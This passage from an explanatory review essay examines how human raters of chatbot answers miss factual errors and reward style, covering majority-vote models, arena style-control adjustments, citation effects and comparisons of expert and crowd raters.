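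The checkers marked factual errors in about 6% of the texts and refusals in about 2%, so the penalty should have reduced the weight of factual errors by roughly 0.18 points and that of refusals by roughly 0.54. Refusals still had a much larger weight, which makes the low weight of factual errors more telling.

### When a bad impression becomes a factual error

Because the regression depends on the error marks, Hosking and colleagues checked them. They sometimes replaced one answer in a pair with the same model's answer to a different request. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time, so they were evidently paying attention. They also correctly marked it as less relevant, and did not mark it more often for repetition or refusal.

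Raters also marked responses as containing more factual errors when the responses were paired with the wrong request. Such a pairing does not make a true statement false, and the instructions had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first, which then affects their individual marks. Psychologists have described such halo effects for a century. In some cases the raters may have had a better reason, since a description of a kettle is false if read as a description of the toaster in the request. Either way, some of the factuality marks record something other than a false statement about the world.

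Crowd workers also miss many real errors. In a second experiment, mainly about the effect of an assertive tone, they marked factual errors in 4.3% of the ordinary answers, but the researchers found errors in 20.3% of a subset they checked themselves. Even if every mark was right, the workers found only about a fifth of the errors, although their instructions told them to look things up.

Missed errors and false alarms both lower the regression's estimate of how much factual errors weigh. If the crowd's marks are all correct but miss errors at the rates just given, every marked answer contains an error, as do about 17% of unmarked ones, and the estimated weight is only slightly too low. False alarms lower it more. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which compares people and models at highlighting faulty passages, reports that only 45.3% of a sample of 108 human marks were judged correct. If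 the marks in Hosking and colleagues' study were that unreliable, 45% of marked answers and 19% of unmarked ones would contain a real error, and the regression would show about a quarter of an error's true weight. A shared halo effect would raise the estimate, because both groups would mark down texts that made a bad impression. Hosking and colleagues' exact weight for factual errors therefore deserves less confidence than Wu and Aji's ratings, where the researchers knew which answers were wrong.

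### Why more votes do not solve the problem

Researchers usually deal with unreliable raters by collecting more votes. Whether that helps depends on why the raters make mistakes, as a simple model shows.

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a more polished one that contains a factual error. Each rater notices the error with probability $d$ and then votes for the correct answer. A rater who does not notice decides on style and picks the correct answer with probability $s$. The correct answer's expected share of the vote is

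$$p = d + (1-d)s$$

If $d = 0.1$ and $s = 0.4$, which are invented values, the correct answer gets a share $p = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$ of the votes. If three independent raters judge the pair and the majority decides, the correct answer wins with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, or 44%. Adding more raters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The correct answer's chance falls to about 21% with 101 raters and below 1% with 1,001.

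If $p$ had been 54% instead, the correct answer would have won 56% of three-person votes and about 79% of votes among 101 people. Majority voting amplifies whichever tendency the raters share. It removes random noise, such as slips of attention and differences of taste, but it cannot correct for most raters overlooking the same error and liking the same polish. A leaderboard with a million votes can therefore have very narrow error margins around a rating that barely reflects factual errors.

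In this model the correct answer wins in the long run only if $d$ exceeds $(0.5-s)/(1-s)$, which is one sixth for $s = 0.4$. Majority voting also loses information from the raters who notice the error. With $d = 0.1$, a panel of three has a 27% chance of including at least one person who notices it, but when exactly one does, the other two outvote that person 36% of the time. A procedure that let that person explain the error to the others would do better.

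The planted-error experiment gives rough values for $d$. A correct answer and a badly wrong one of the same length should be about equally attractive in style, so $s$ is near 0.5. The crowd's ratings then imply a $d$ of about 0.19 for the long answers and 0.09 for the short ones, while the experts' ratings imply about 0.65 and 0.51. Here $d$ covers both noticing an error and letting it decide the vote, because a vote records only the outcome.

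They nevertheless suggest how little errors would affect a leaderboard. If two models gave equally appealing answers, but one never erred and the other made a serious error in one of every five answers, then with $d = 0.1$ the accurate model would win 51% of votes and lead by about 7 rating points. If raters noticed every error and voted against it, the accurate model would win 60% and lead by 70 points.

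### Could a low weight be reasonable?

Not every factual error should lower an overall rating by much. A refusal gives the user nothing, whereas a good set of instructions with one wrong detail may still be useful, so it makes sense for a single refusal to lower the rating more than a single error. The harm an error does also depends on the request. A wrong publication year matters in a bibliography but hardly at all in a birthday poem. If models rarely make errors on the kinds of requests people send, errors will have little effect on the average rating, however severely raters penalise each one.

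These are good reasons for a modest weight, but they don't explain the crowd's behaviour very well. People who deliberately overlooked trivial errors would still object to serious ones. Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated long answers with three major errors only 7 points below those with three minor ones, while the experts rated them 132 points lower. Even when asked separately about accuracy, the crowd hardly distinguished short correct answers from short answers full of major errors. It seems much more likely that the crowd missed the errors than that they judged them unimportant.

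*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people first stated their priorities and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, just behind helpfulness and well ahead of creativity. But their ratings of the answers were associated with length, formatting, refusal language and other features the survey had not asked about at least as strongly as with text measures meant to capture the stated priorities.

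People readily call almost anything important in a survey, so 88.7 should not be taken too literally. Chen and colleagues also measured factuality through features of the text without checking the answers' claims, so their results cannot show how participants treated actual errors. Still, it is hard to argue from these data that raters think facts matter little.

Another weakness of the frequency argument is that a rare error can be the one that matters. An evaluator choosing a model for medical questions would want to know if one answer in a thousand recommended a dangerous dose, but that answer would barely change the average rating even if raters caught the error.

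### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

All the models in these experiments date from 2023. Today's models probably make fewer glaring errors, and the errors that remain may be harder to see, which would lower $d$. This is a guess, since there appears to be no published replication of either study with current models.

The closest newer test was almost a by-product of research on automatic judges. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) needed pairs of answers with a known winner to test such judges. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote two answers to each of 100 factual questions. The researchers then inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer by hand, trying not to alter its style, and corrected any obvious errors in the other. In one pair, the answers differ on whether the Leaning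 Tower of Pisa has eight storeys or nine.

Three non-expert raters declared a tie 18% of the time and otherwise picked the more accurate answer in 76.8% of cases. That is considerably better than Wu and Aji's crowd, and it shows that ordinary raters can often find planted errors when little else separates the answers. It does not show what they would do if the wrong answer were also longer or more polished, and three people are too few to represent crowd workers. Giving raters the evidence does not guarantee a much higher figure either. In a small check in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters who could see the source text agreed with an automatic correctness score in 41 of 57 untied comparisons, or 72%.

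*REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025) used a design closer to that of Hosking and colleagues. Three in-house annotators compared pairs of answers to about 1,000 Russian requests, separately for ten types of error and then overall. The models were small and mostly of the Llama 2 generation. Under both Elo and Bradley–Terry, the model that ranked first for factuality also ranked first overall, while a different model led on fluency. Facts may have weighed heavily in the overall verdicts, but a good general impression could just as easily have raised an answer's factuality mark, because the same three people gave all the verdicts on each pair.

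## Which features of style win votes

If factual errors affect overall ratings so little, most votes must depend on something else, probably style, meaning every feature of an answer except the truth of its content. Researchers have studied the influence of style by deliberately changing answers and by looking for patterns in large collections of votes.

### An assertive tone

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used instructions to change the tone of five models' answers. One instruction told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, and another to sound authoritative and persuasive. A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth for long words and technical terms. Including those written without any of these instructions, the models produced 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowd workers, who never saw the instructions, scored the answers' overall quality,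 marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were.

A change of tone can also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. Leaving out refusals, they compared the share of answers with a factual error according to each group:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
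| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found errors there about twice as often as in the cautious ones. The workers caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers and 57% in cautious ones, compared with about a fifth in ordinary answers. The 57% is probably too high, because a hesitant tone may have led workers to mark true statements as false.

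The researchers' own figures come from about 60 answers per instruction, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and describe their marks as not strictly unbiased. The crowd's figures come from about five times as many answers. The safest conclusion is that workers found fewer errors in assertive answers, even though there is no evidence that those answers were more accurate. Complex language hardly changed how often the crowd marked factual errors.

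Across all the answers, overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues warn that it is unclear which causes which, since people may also hear a good answer as more assertive. This is more likely because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is usually persuasive. The instructions about tone also changed the content of the answers. Asked for a sloe gin recipe in a cautious tone, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, so a low score for that answer would have little to do with tone.

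Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. But the models differ in many other ways, and Cohere's Command 52B, which was also tuned on preference scores, was the least assertive for its quality. It had the highest average quality score of the five models, so a model evidently doesn't need an unusually assertive tone to be rated well.

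### Adjusting ratings for style

Arenas collect far more votes than a paid experiment, but nobody controls the style of the answers, so analysts have to adjust for it afterwards. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang published the best-known adjustment in August 2024, after GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, had ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, they suggested style as an explanation and reported that the ranking changed once they controlled for length and layout.

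Their method adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\xi_A-\xi_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)}}$$

Here $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the models' coefficients, as before, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's weight. The four features are the answer's length and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. If the answers have values $f_A$ and $f_B$ for a feature, $z_k$ is $(f_A-f_B)/(f_A+f_B)$, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. The length difference between answers of 600 and 300 words is therefore the same as between answers of 60 and 30 words.

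*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the style weights that Arena published in 2024. The weight for length was 0.249, and the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. One standard deviation of extra length is therefore associated with odds of winning about 1.28 times as high ($e^{0.249}$). Between two otherwise equal models, the longer answer would win 56% of decisive votes, equivalent to a lead of 43 points on the rating scale.

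Suppose model A wins 60% of its decisive votes against B, a lead of 70 rating points, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. The adjustment attributes 43 of those points to length and leaves A with a lead of 27, which corresponds to winning 54%. The adjusted rating therefore predicts how the two models would compare if their answers had the same measured style, even if that rarely happens in practice.

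Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of style control that also counts emojis and grades each answer's sentiment from very negative to very positive.

Adjusting ratings for style can also hide faults that have little to do with style. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes battles in which GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short and have no lists. A regression that includes length but not refusals will therefore attribute some of the votes lost through refusals to brevity, and raise the model's adjusted rating accordingly.

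### Formatting, length and vocabulary in a French arena

The most detailed recent analysis comes from the French arena Compar:IA. Zilinskas and colleagues studied about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models, measuring only the text that was on the screen when the user voted. They fitted the style weights in several ways. The table gives the change in the odds of winning that goes with one standard deviation more of each feature:

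| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

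Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 tokens, so it hardly depends on the answer's length. The 16.8% for vocabulary variety would raise a 50% win rate to 54%, and the 11.0% for bold text would raise it to 53%. These advantages are modest in a single vote, but a model that always writes this way benefits from them in every battle.

Most of the figures shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have headers, lists and bold text. When researchers fit one of these features alone, its weight includes part of the effect of the others. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only bold text and vocabulary variety have reasonably stable weights.

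French voters may care about length as much as Arena's voters do, even though the figure for length is small. The last column also adjusts for a simpler measure of vocabulary that falls automatically as text gets longer, so length and that measure capture much of the same effect. Zilinskas and colleagues also used plain differences between answers, while Arena uses relative ones.

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large 2512 from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live leaderboard, which covers a somewhat different set of votes, switching on style control in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

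The ratings changed less than these jumps suggest. Ratings before and after the formatting adjustment correlated at 0.985, and the two sets predicted different winners in only 5.3% of battles. When many models have nearly the same rating, a small change can move one of them past twenty others.

### Citations as a cue

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web and found that answers with more citations tended to win. They then tested whether votes depended on the sources supporting the claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with its cited page and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

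When the researchers added these counts to the Bradley–Terry model, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters seem to have rewarded citations almost regardless of whether they supported the claim, perhaps because few voters opened the links.

This result needs some caution because a page labelled irrelevant might still be useful to the reader, and a null result for contradicting citations may only mean that there were too few to measure. The main text also doesn't mention adjusting for length in this fit, although longer answers have more room for citations and length had a coefficient of 0.33 across all the votes. Voters did respond to the kind of source. Citing Wikipedia was associated with slightly fewer wins, and on one question about sports news, an answer that cited it lost to one that cited more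 recent reporting.

Academic raters seem to have different preferences. In August 2026 Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed two collections of votes on answers to scientific questions. SciArena contains 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by annotators with PhD-level training. The raters could consult the cited sources. The table shows how the chance of winning changed with one standard deviation more of each feature, after adjustment for the others and for how much content the two answers shared:

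| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 points |
| Length of answer | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |

A citation mismatch is a numbered citation without an entry in the reference list, or an entry that is never cited in the text. Raters can spot this without opening any source, so the penalty for mismatches doesn't show that they checked whether the sources supported the claims.

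Part of the difference between how academics and the public responded to citations comes from what the two studies measured. Hou and colleagues define diversity as $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2, and so does one that cites the same four twice each. With diversity held fixed, "more citations" therefore largely means citing the same sources again. Miroyan and colleagues did not hold diversity fixed, so their positive coefficient may partly reflect a liking for more sources, which the academics shared.

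The tasks also differ. In SciArena, both models receive the same retrieved papers, so a higher number of citations does not show which model searched better. In Search Arena, models do their own searching, and a version of one model that retrieved more web material won 63.9% of its battles, compared with 57.6% for the version that retrieved less. A long list of sources may be a fair sign of a more thorough answer in that setting.

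Neither study had members of the public and academics judge the same pairs, so the results don't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues' two groups were both academic, and length had a large effect in one and no clear effect in the other.

### Bias or quality?

A positive weight for length or layout does not prove that voters are biased, because a longer answer may be more complete and headings can make an answer easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, highlighting and similar signals helped people learn from teaching material.

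Some voting patterns on Compar:IA seem to reflect how useful the answers were. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer answers, as one would expect if voters disliked incomplete answers and cared little about padding. Bold text was associated with more wins for explanations and summaries but not for translations, where it has no obvious purpose.

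Another pattern fits the idea of a superficial cue. With all features included, the figure for bold text was 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and 3.1% when they had continued the conversation. Voters who had seen more of the models may have relied less on appearance. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may make different requests.

A short formula shows why more votes of the same kind cannot settle the matter. Let $b$ be the direct effect of a style feature on votes, $a$ the effect of quality that the regression does not measure, and $\delta$ the average difference in that quality that goes with one standard deviation more of the feature. The fitted weight is then approximately

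$$\gamma \approx b + a\delta$$

The 19% higher odds for bold text correspond to $\gamma = b + a\delta = 0.17$, and the votes determine only this sum. Voters might like bold text itself, in which case $b = 0.17$ and $\delta = 0$. Or they might not care about bold text, but the answers with more of it might be better organised, so that $b = 0$ and $a\delta = 0.17$.

Giving each model its own coefficient removes constant differences in quality between models, but not differences between answers by the same model. A model may write longer and better organised answers on subjects it handles well. Arena acknowledges a similar problem in its adjustment for sentiment, since answers with a positive tone may also be better.

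In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model, and people voted on the results, partly at a conference on language models. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. One model's median answer was only 473 characters long, and a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150. Adjusting for style raised its rating by 91 points, although it stayed in last place. The model deserved those points if its answers were concise, but the adjustment removed a legitimate penalty if they left out things people needed. Huang and colleagues lean towards the second reading because they think people preferred complete and detailed answers.

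### What experiments can add

Researchers can separate $b$ from $a\delta$ by taking one text and randomly showing it with or without bold type, headings or lists. Both versions then have the same content, so $\delta$ is zero and any difference in votes is due to the formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas do this. Hosking and colleagues' hidden instructions are a weaker test because the models rewrote their answers, and Wu and Aji's long and short versions also differed in content.

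Hou and colleagues tested four model judges this way, using the ResearchQA answers. They changed only the reference list, not the text or its numbered citations. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles reduced the judges' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses between entries, so the links no longer matched the titles, reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The judges could not open the links, so they were responding to how plausible the list looked. Human raters may behave differently, but the same design would work with them.

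A clean experiment could show that bold type wins votes, but not whether it helps readers. The version with bold type might win because readers find the main point faster. To check, researchers would also have to test how quickly and accurately people could use each version. In a ranking meant to reflect knowledge, however, any votes won by bold type are a distortion, because bold type does not make a statement truer.

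### Do adjusted rankings track ability better?

If style mostly distorted the votes, removing it should bring an arena's ranking closer to tests with checkable answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such measures. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order, and 0 that there was no relation:

| Capability measure | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
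|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
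| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. None of the changes from the formatting adjustment is statistically clear, and the seven results are not independent because many of the same models appear in several rows. The comparison also omits GPT-5.3 on the broadest measure, so it cannot show whether that model's jump to first place was justified. Huang and colleagues likewise found that adjustment made almost no difference across their ten models, with progress on benchmarks correlating with human ratings at 0.73 before and 0.72 after.

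The most likely reason is that stronger models also tend to write in ways people like, so adjusting for style removes some information about ability along with any bias. Even if so, the raw ranking is not a good measure of ability, as the imitation models' high ratings showed. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, because a large gap between a model's two positions at least shows that its rank depends heavily on how its answers look.

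## What changes when the rater knows the subject

Recruiting raters who know the subject is a more direct remedy than adjusting votes for style, which cannot make up for knowledge the raters lacked. Several teams have compared such experts with crowd workers, but their results are hard to interpret because "expert" can mean different things, and most studies varied more than one of these at once.

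### What an expert may have that a crowd worker lacks

General education, training in the field, familiarity with the particular question, and time and sources for checking are separate advantages, and a rater can have any one without the others. Suppose an answer claims that blood thinners break up clots, which they don't. A lawyer's general education is little help here. A biologist has training in a related field but may not remember how these drugs work. A patient who takes them may have learned this fact from a doctor, without having any qualifications. Anyone with ten minutes and a search engine can look it up.

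The distinction matters in practice because checking can make up for missing knowledge. If a rater already knows that a claim is false with probability $k$, and otherwise finds out by checking with probability $c$, the chance of catching the error is

$$k + (1-k)c$$

In an invented example where neither rater checks any claims, a crowd worker with $k = 0.1$ catches 10% of errors and a specialist with $k = 0.5$ catches 50%. With enough time and sources to settle half of the unfamiliar claims, the crowd worker would catch 55%. A study that compares slow specialists with hurried crowd workers therefore cannot show whether knowledge or time made the difference. Wu and Aji's degree-holding raters were not subject specialists.

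Raters who declare expertise are sometimes no more accurate than those who don't. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in the English language on the recruitment platform Prolific got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local students with a background in the subject got 80.8%. The researchers suspect that Prolific's description of the expertise category did not make clear that it meant linguistics.

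### Specialists and crowd workers on long answers

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law. Each had at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. They compared pairs of long answers to questions from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. Some pairs contained a popular human answer and one from GPT-3, and others contained two human answers. For each of 260 judgements, an expert chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining why, which took 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers did not measure how familiar the experts were with the particular questions.

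The researchers then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowd workers who had judged WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that used web pages to answer questions. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and the crowd workers in 20. Experts also named completeness as a decisive reason more often (12 times, compared with 6), while crowd workers more often named conciseness and specific detail. Both groups named ease of understanding most often.

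The gap in mentions of factuality is too large to be explained by chance, but the gap for completeness could be. Subject knowledge is only one possible cause. The two groups judged different questions, with answers from different models, and the crowd had retrieved documents to check claims against. Crowd workers could also skip the explanation, and those who wrote one wrote about a third as much as the experts, so they had less room to mention anything. WebGPT's evaluators collected verdicts on factual accuracy separately, so the crowd may have seen less reason to mention it again.

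These counts also record what raters wrote about, not whether they were right. Xu and colleagues call the experts better judges of factuality but did not test them on answers with known errors. Their examples are still persuasive. In one, an expert caught the claim about blood thinners. Another expert, comparing two explanations of baldness, pointed out that both omitted genetics. A crowd worker with a few retrieved articles would probably not notice the omission.

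### The same pairs judged by both groups

The MultiPref dataset, released in 2024, avoids the problem of different questions. It contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, August 2026), an unreviewed, single-author preprint, compares the two groups' verdicts.

Each group had two raters, so any disagreement left the group without a majority. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. Jha therefore concentrated on 2,885 comparisons where the two raters in each group agreed with each other. The crowd workers and experts gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet the six models ranked in the same order whichever group's verdicts Jha used.

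It is tempting to read the 9.2% as the effect of expertise. But two pairs of people from the same group would also contradict each other now and then. Suppose that every rater, expert or not, has a two-thirds chance of choosing the generally preferred answer, a one-sixth chance of choosing the other and a one-sixth chance of declaring a tie. Two raters then agree on $(2/3)^2 + (1/6)^2 + (1/6)^2$, or exactly half, of the comparisons, which is almost the rate for the MultiPref experts. If two such pairs of raters are each unanimous, the chance that they name opposite winners is

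$$\frac{2\,(2/3)^2\,(1/6)^2}{(1/2)^2} \approx 9.9\%$$

The chance that they differ in any way, including over ties, is 20.4%, so ordinary disagreement could produce figures close to Jha's even if the groups did not differ.

This calculation probably exaggerates, because some comparisons are so easy that nearly everyone agrees, and expertise may well explain part of the 9.2%. Measuring how much would require comparing how often an expert disagrees with a crowd worker and how often two crowd workers disagree. Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, is another reason for caution. Its two groups were the benchmark's creators and recruited experts, neither an ordinary crowd, yet they chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 comparisons on which each group was unanimous.

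### Why the six-model ranking stayed the same

Experts can reverse many of the crowd's verdicts without changing how the models rank, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the crowd prefers model A in 600 of 1,000 comparisons and model B in 400, and experts reverse 46 verdicts in each direction. A still wins by 600 to 400, but the two groups disagree on 92 comparisons. An unchanged ranking is therefore not evidence that individual verdicts are reliable, which matters to anyone who needs them, for instance to train a model or test a model judge.

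In MultiPref the cancellation was incomplete. Switching from expert to crowd verdicts changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours in the ranking change places when the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them and favours the lower model. That difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, roughly $\sqrt{2}$ times 1.9. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, two models $g$ points apart change places with probability

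$$q = \Phi(-g/2.6)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $K$ evenly spaced models, and treating each pair of neighbours as independent, the chance that at least one pair changes places is $1-(1-q)^{K-1}$. The six models covered a range of about 20 points, and fitting more models into the same range gives:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair changes places | Chance of any change (Jha's estimate) |
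|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

With ten models there are more pairs that could change places, and each is more likely to do so because the gaps are smaller.

The exact figure of 0.86 is not very reliable, because the formula assumes that the models are evenly spaced. When Jha checked the method by repeatedly resampling the real comparisons, at least one of the six models moved in 28% of the resamples. The formula predicts the same percentage for even spacing, but the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With those gaps it predicts a change about 61% of the time, so the match looks like a coincidence. The broader conclusion is safer, because it depends only on the gaps being small compared with the shifts. In the ranking published with LMArena's code, ten models fit into 63 rating points, so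 the gaps average roughly one percentage point of win rate, smaller than those in the ten-model row of the table.

### Familiarity with the particular question

Few studies have directly tested how raters' familiarity with a topic affects their votes. No published experiment appears to have asked the same raters to choose between answers both on subjects they know and on subjects they don't, with known errors in some of the answers. The closest studies measured something slightly different.

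In the most recent study, *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (January 2026), Li, Chen and Demartini tested 30 university students in a laboratory. Half were from chemical or environmental engineering. Each student gave an opinion on eight news topics, four about chemicals and four about other matters such as banning TikTok. They rated their familiarity with each topic from 1 to 5, read five short texts about it, some written by AI, and said whether they had changed their minds. Each extra point of familiarity was associated with about 39% lower odds of changing opinion.

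The study compared students with and without domain training and also measured their familiarity with each topic, which few others have done. But it measured changes in opinion rather than ratings of answers, and the researchers had fact-checked every text, so there were no planted errors to catch. A student who kept an opinion after reading accurate information may have been well informed or just stubborn. In interviews, students with a chemistry background said they could check claims in their field quickly. However, on half the topics the researchers had swapped the labels showing which texts were AI-written, and even these students believed the false labels.

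*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) comes closer to what is needed. In the study, 102 first- and second-year physics students were given three questions. Most had already seen the first, an exercise on rolling motion, with its solution. The second applied recent lectures on waves. The third asked why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a stirred glass of water, which was new to most of them. Before reading any answers, the students estimated how many points out of six they would score on each question in an exam.

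Students then rated four answers to each question, all labelled as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had written three of them, and each was wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. The researchers had written the fourth, a correct solution in the same plain style. Students rated the language of all the answers about equally. On the first two questions, they gave the correct solution the highest marks for accuracy, and its lead was larger among students who estimated their own knowledge as higher. On the third, they rated one of ChatGPT's answers as accurate as the correct solution.

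This is the best direct evidence that familiarity helps raters recognise that a fluent answer is wrong, because the same people did well on known material and badly on unknown material. But the unfamiliar question was also the hardest, and each question had its own set of wrong answers, so some of the difference may come from how easy the errors were to spot. Familiarity with the first question also partly meant remembering its solution. Arena voters sometimes ask questions they know the answer to, but someone who wants to learn something is in the same position as the students were with the third question.

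Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, planted errors and found no such benefit. In their main test of factual errors, 96 Mechanical Turk workers each read one answer to each of ten questions, rated their familiarity with the topic, and then rated the answer's factual correctness on a four-point scale. Half of the answer versions contained false information. One recommended that a wine-loving hiker go to Catalonia instead of Argentina for Malbec, which is not produced in the region it named.

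Workers' ratings varied with their familiarity with the subject, but the researchers found no significant evidence that familiar workers were better at telling true answers from false ones. They also report that the planted errors had no significant effect on ratings. That claim is doubtful, because their table gives a p-value of 0.014 for the effect of errors on perceived correctness, below their threshold of 0.05. Even if that effect is real, it was small. With 96 people, a difference in the effect between familiar and unfamiliar workers would be even harder to detect, so the null result is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't help.

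Two differences in design may explain why the physics students did better. The students estimated whether they could answer the exact question, while the crowd workers rated their familiarity with its topic, and a keen hiker who enjoys wine may not know where Malbec grows. The students also saw four answers to the same question, so when two contradicted each other, they could tell that at least one was wrong. A crowd worker who sees only one answer gets no such warning. Pairwise voting is closer to the students' situation, provided that voters read both answers and notice any contradiction.

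Studies of related tasks have also mostly failed to find an effect of subject knowledge. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged eight real claims with AI support, and a scale for prior knowledge distinguished having seen a claim before from knowing whether it was true. Prior knowledge did not appear to change the main findings. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, medical experts identified the AI-written text in 72% of decisions and humanities experts in 65%, but with 35 participants this gap could easily be due to chance. Familiarity with the topic also made no significant difference, though guessing who wrote a text is a different skill from finding its errors.

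The evidence is clearer for people who lack the relevant knowledge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes experiments in which participants without specialised knowledge answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a model's answer and explanation. They sided with the model 82% of the time. Overruling it did not make their answers more accurate, since they were right in 33% of those cases and the model had been right in 39%.

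Most of the 25 ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) said they could generally recognise wrong answers, especially on subjects they knew. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a test, because people can't count the errors they missed. One interviewee sometimes recognised an error by the answer's odd phrasing, a clue that is missing when a model writes false statements fluently.

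### The limits of experts

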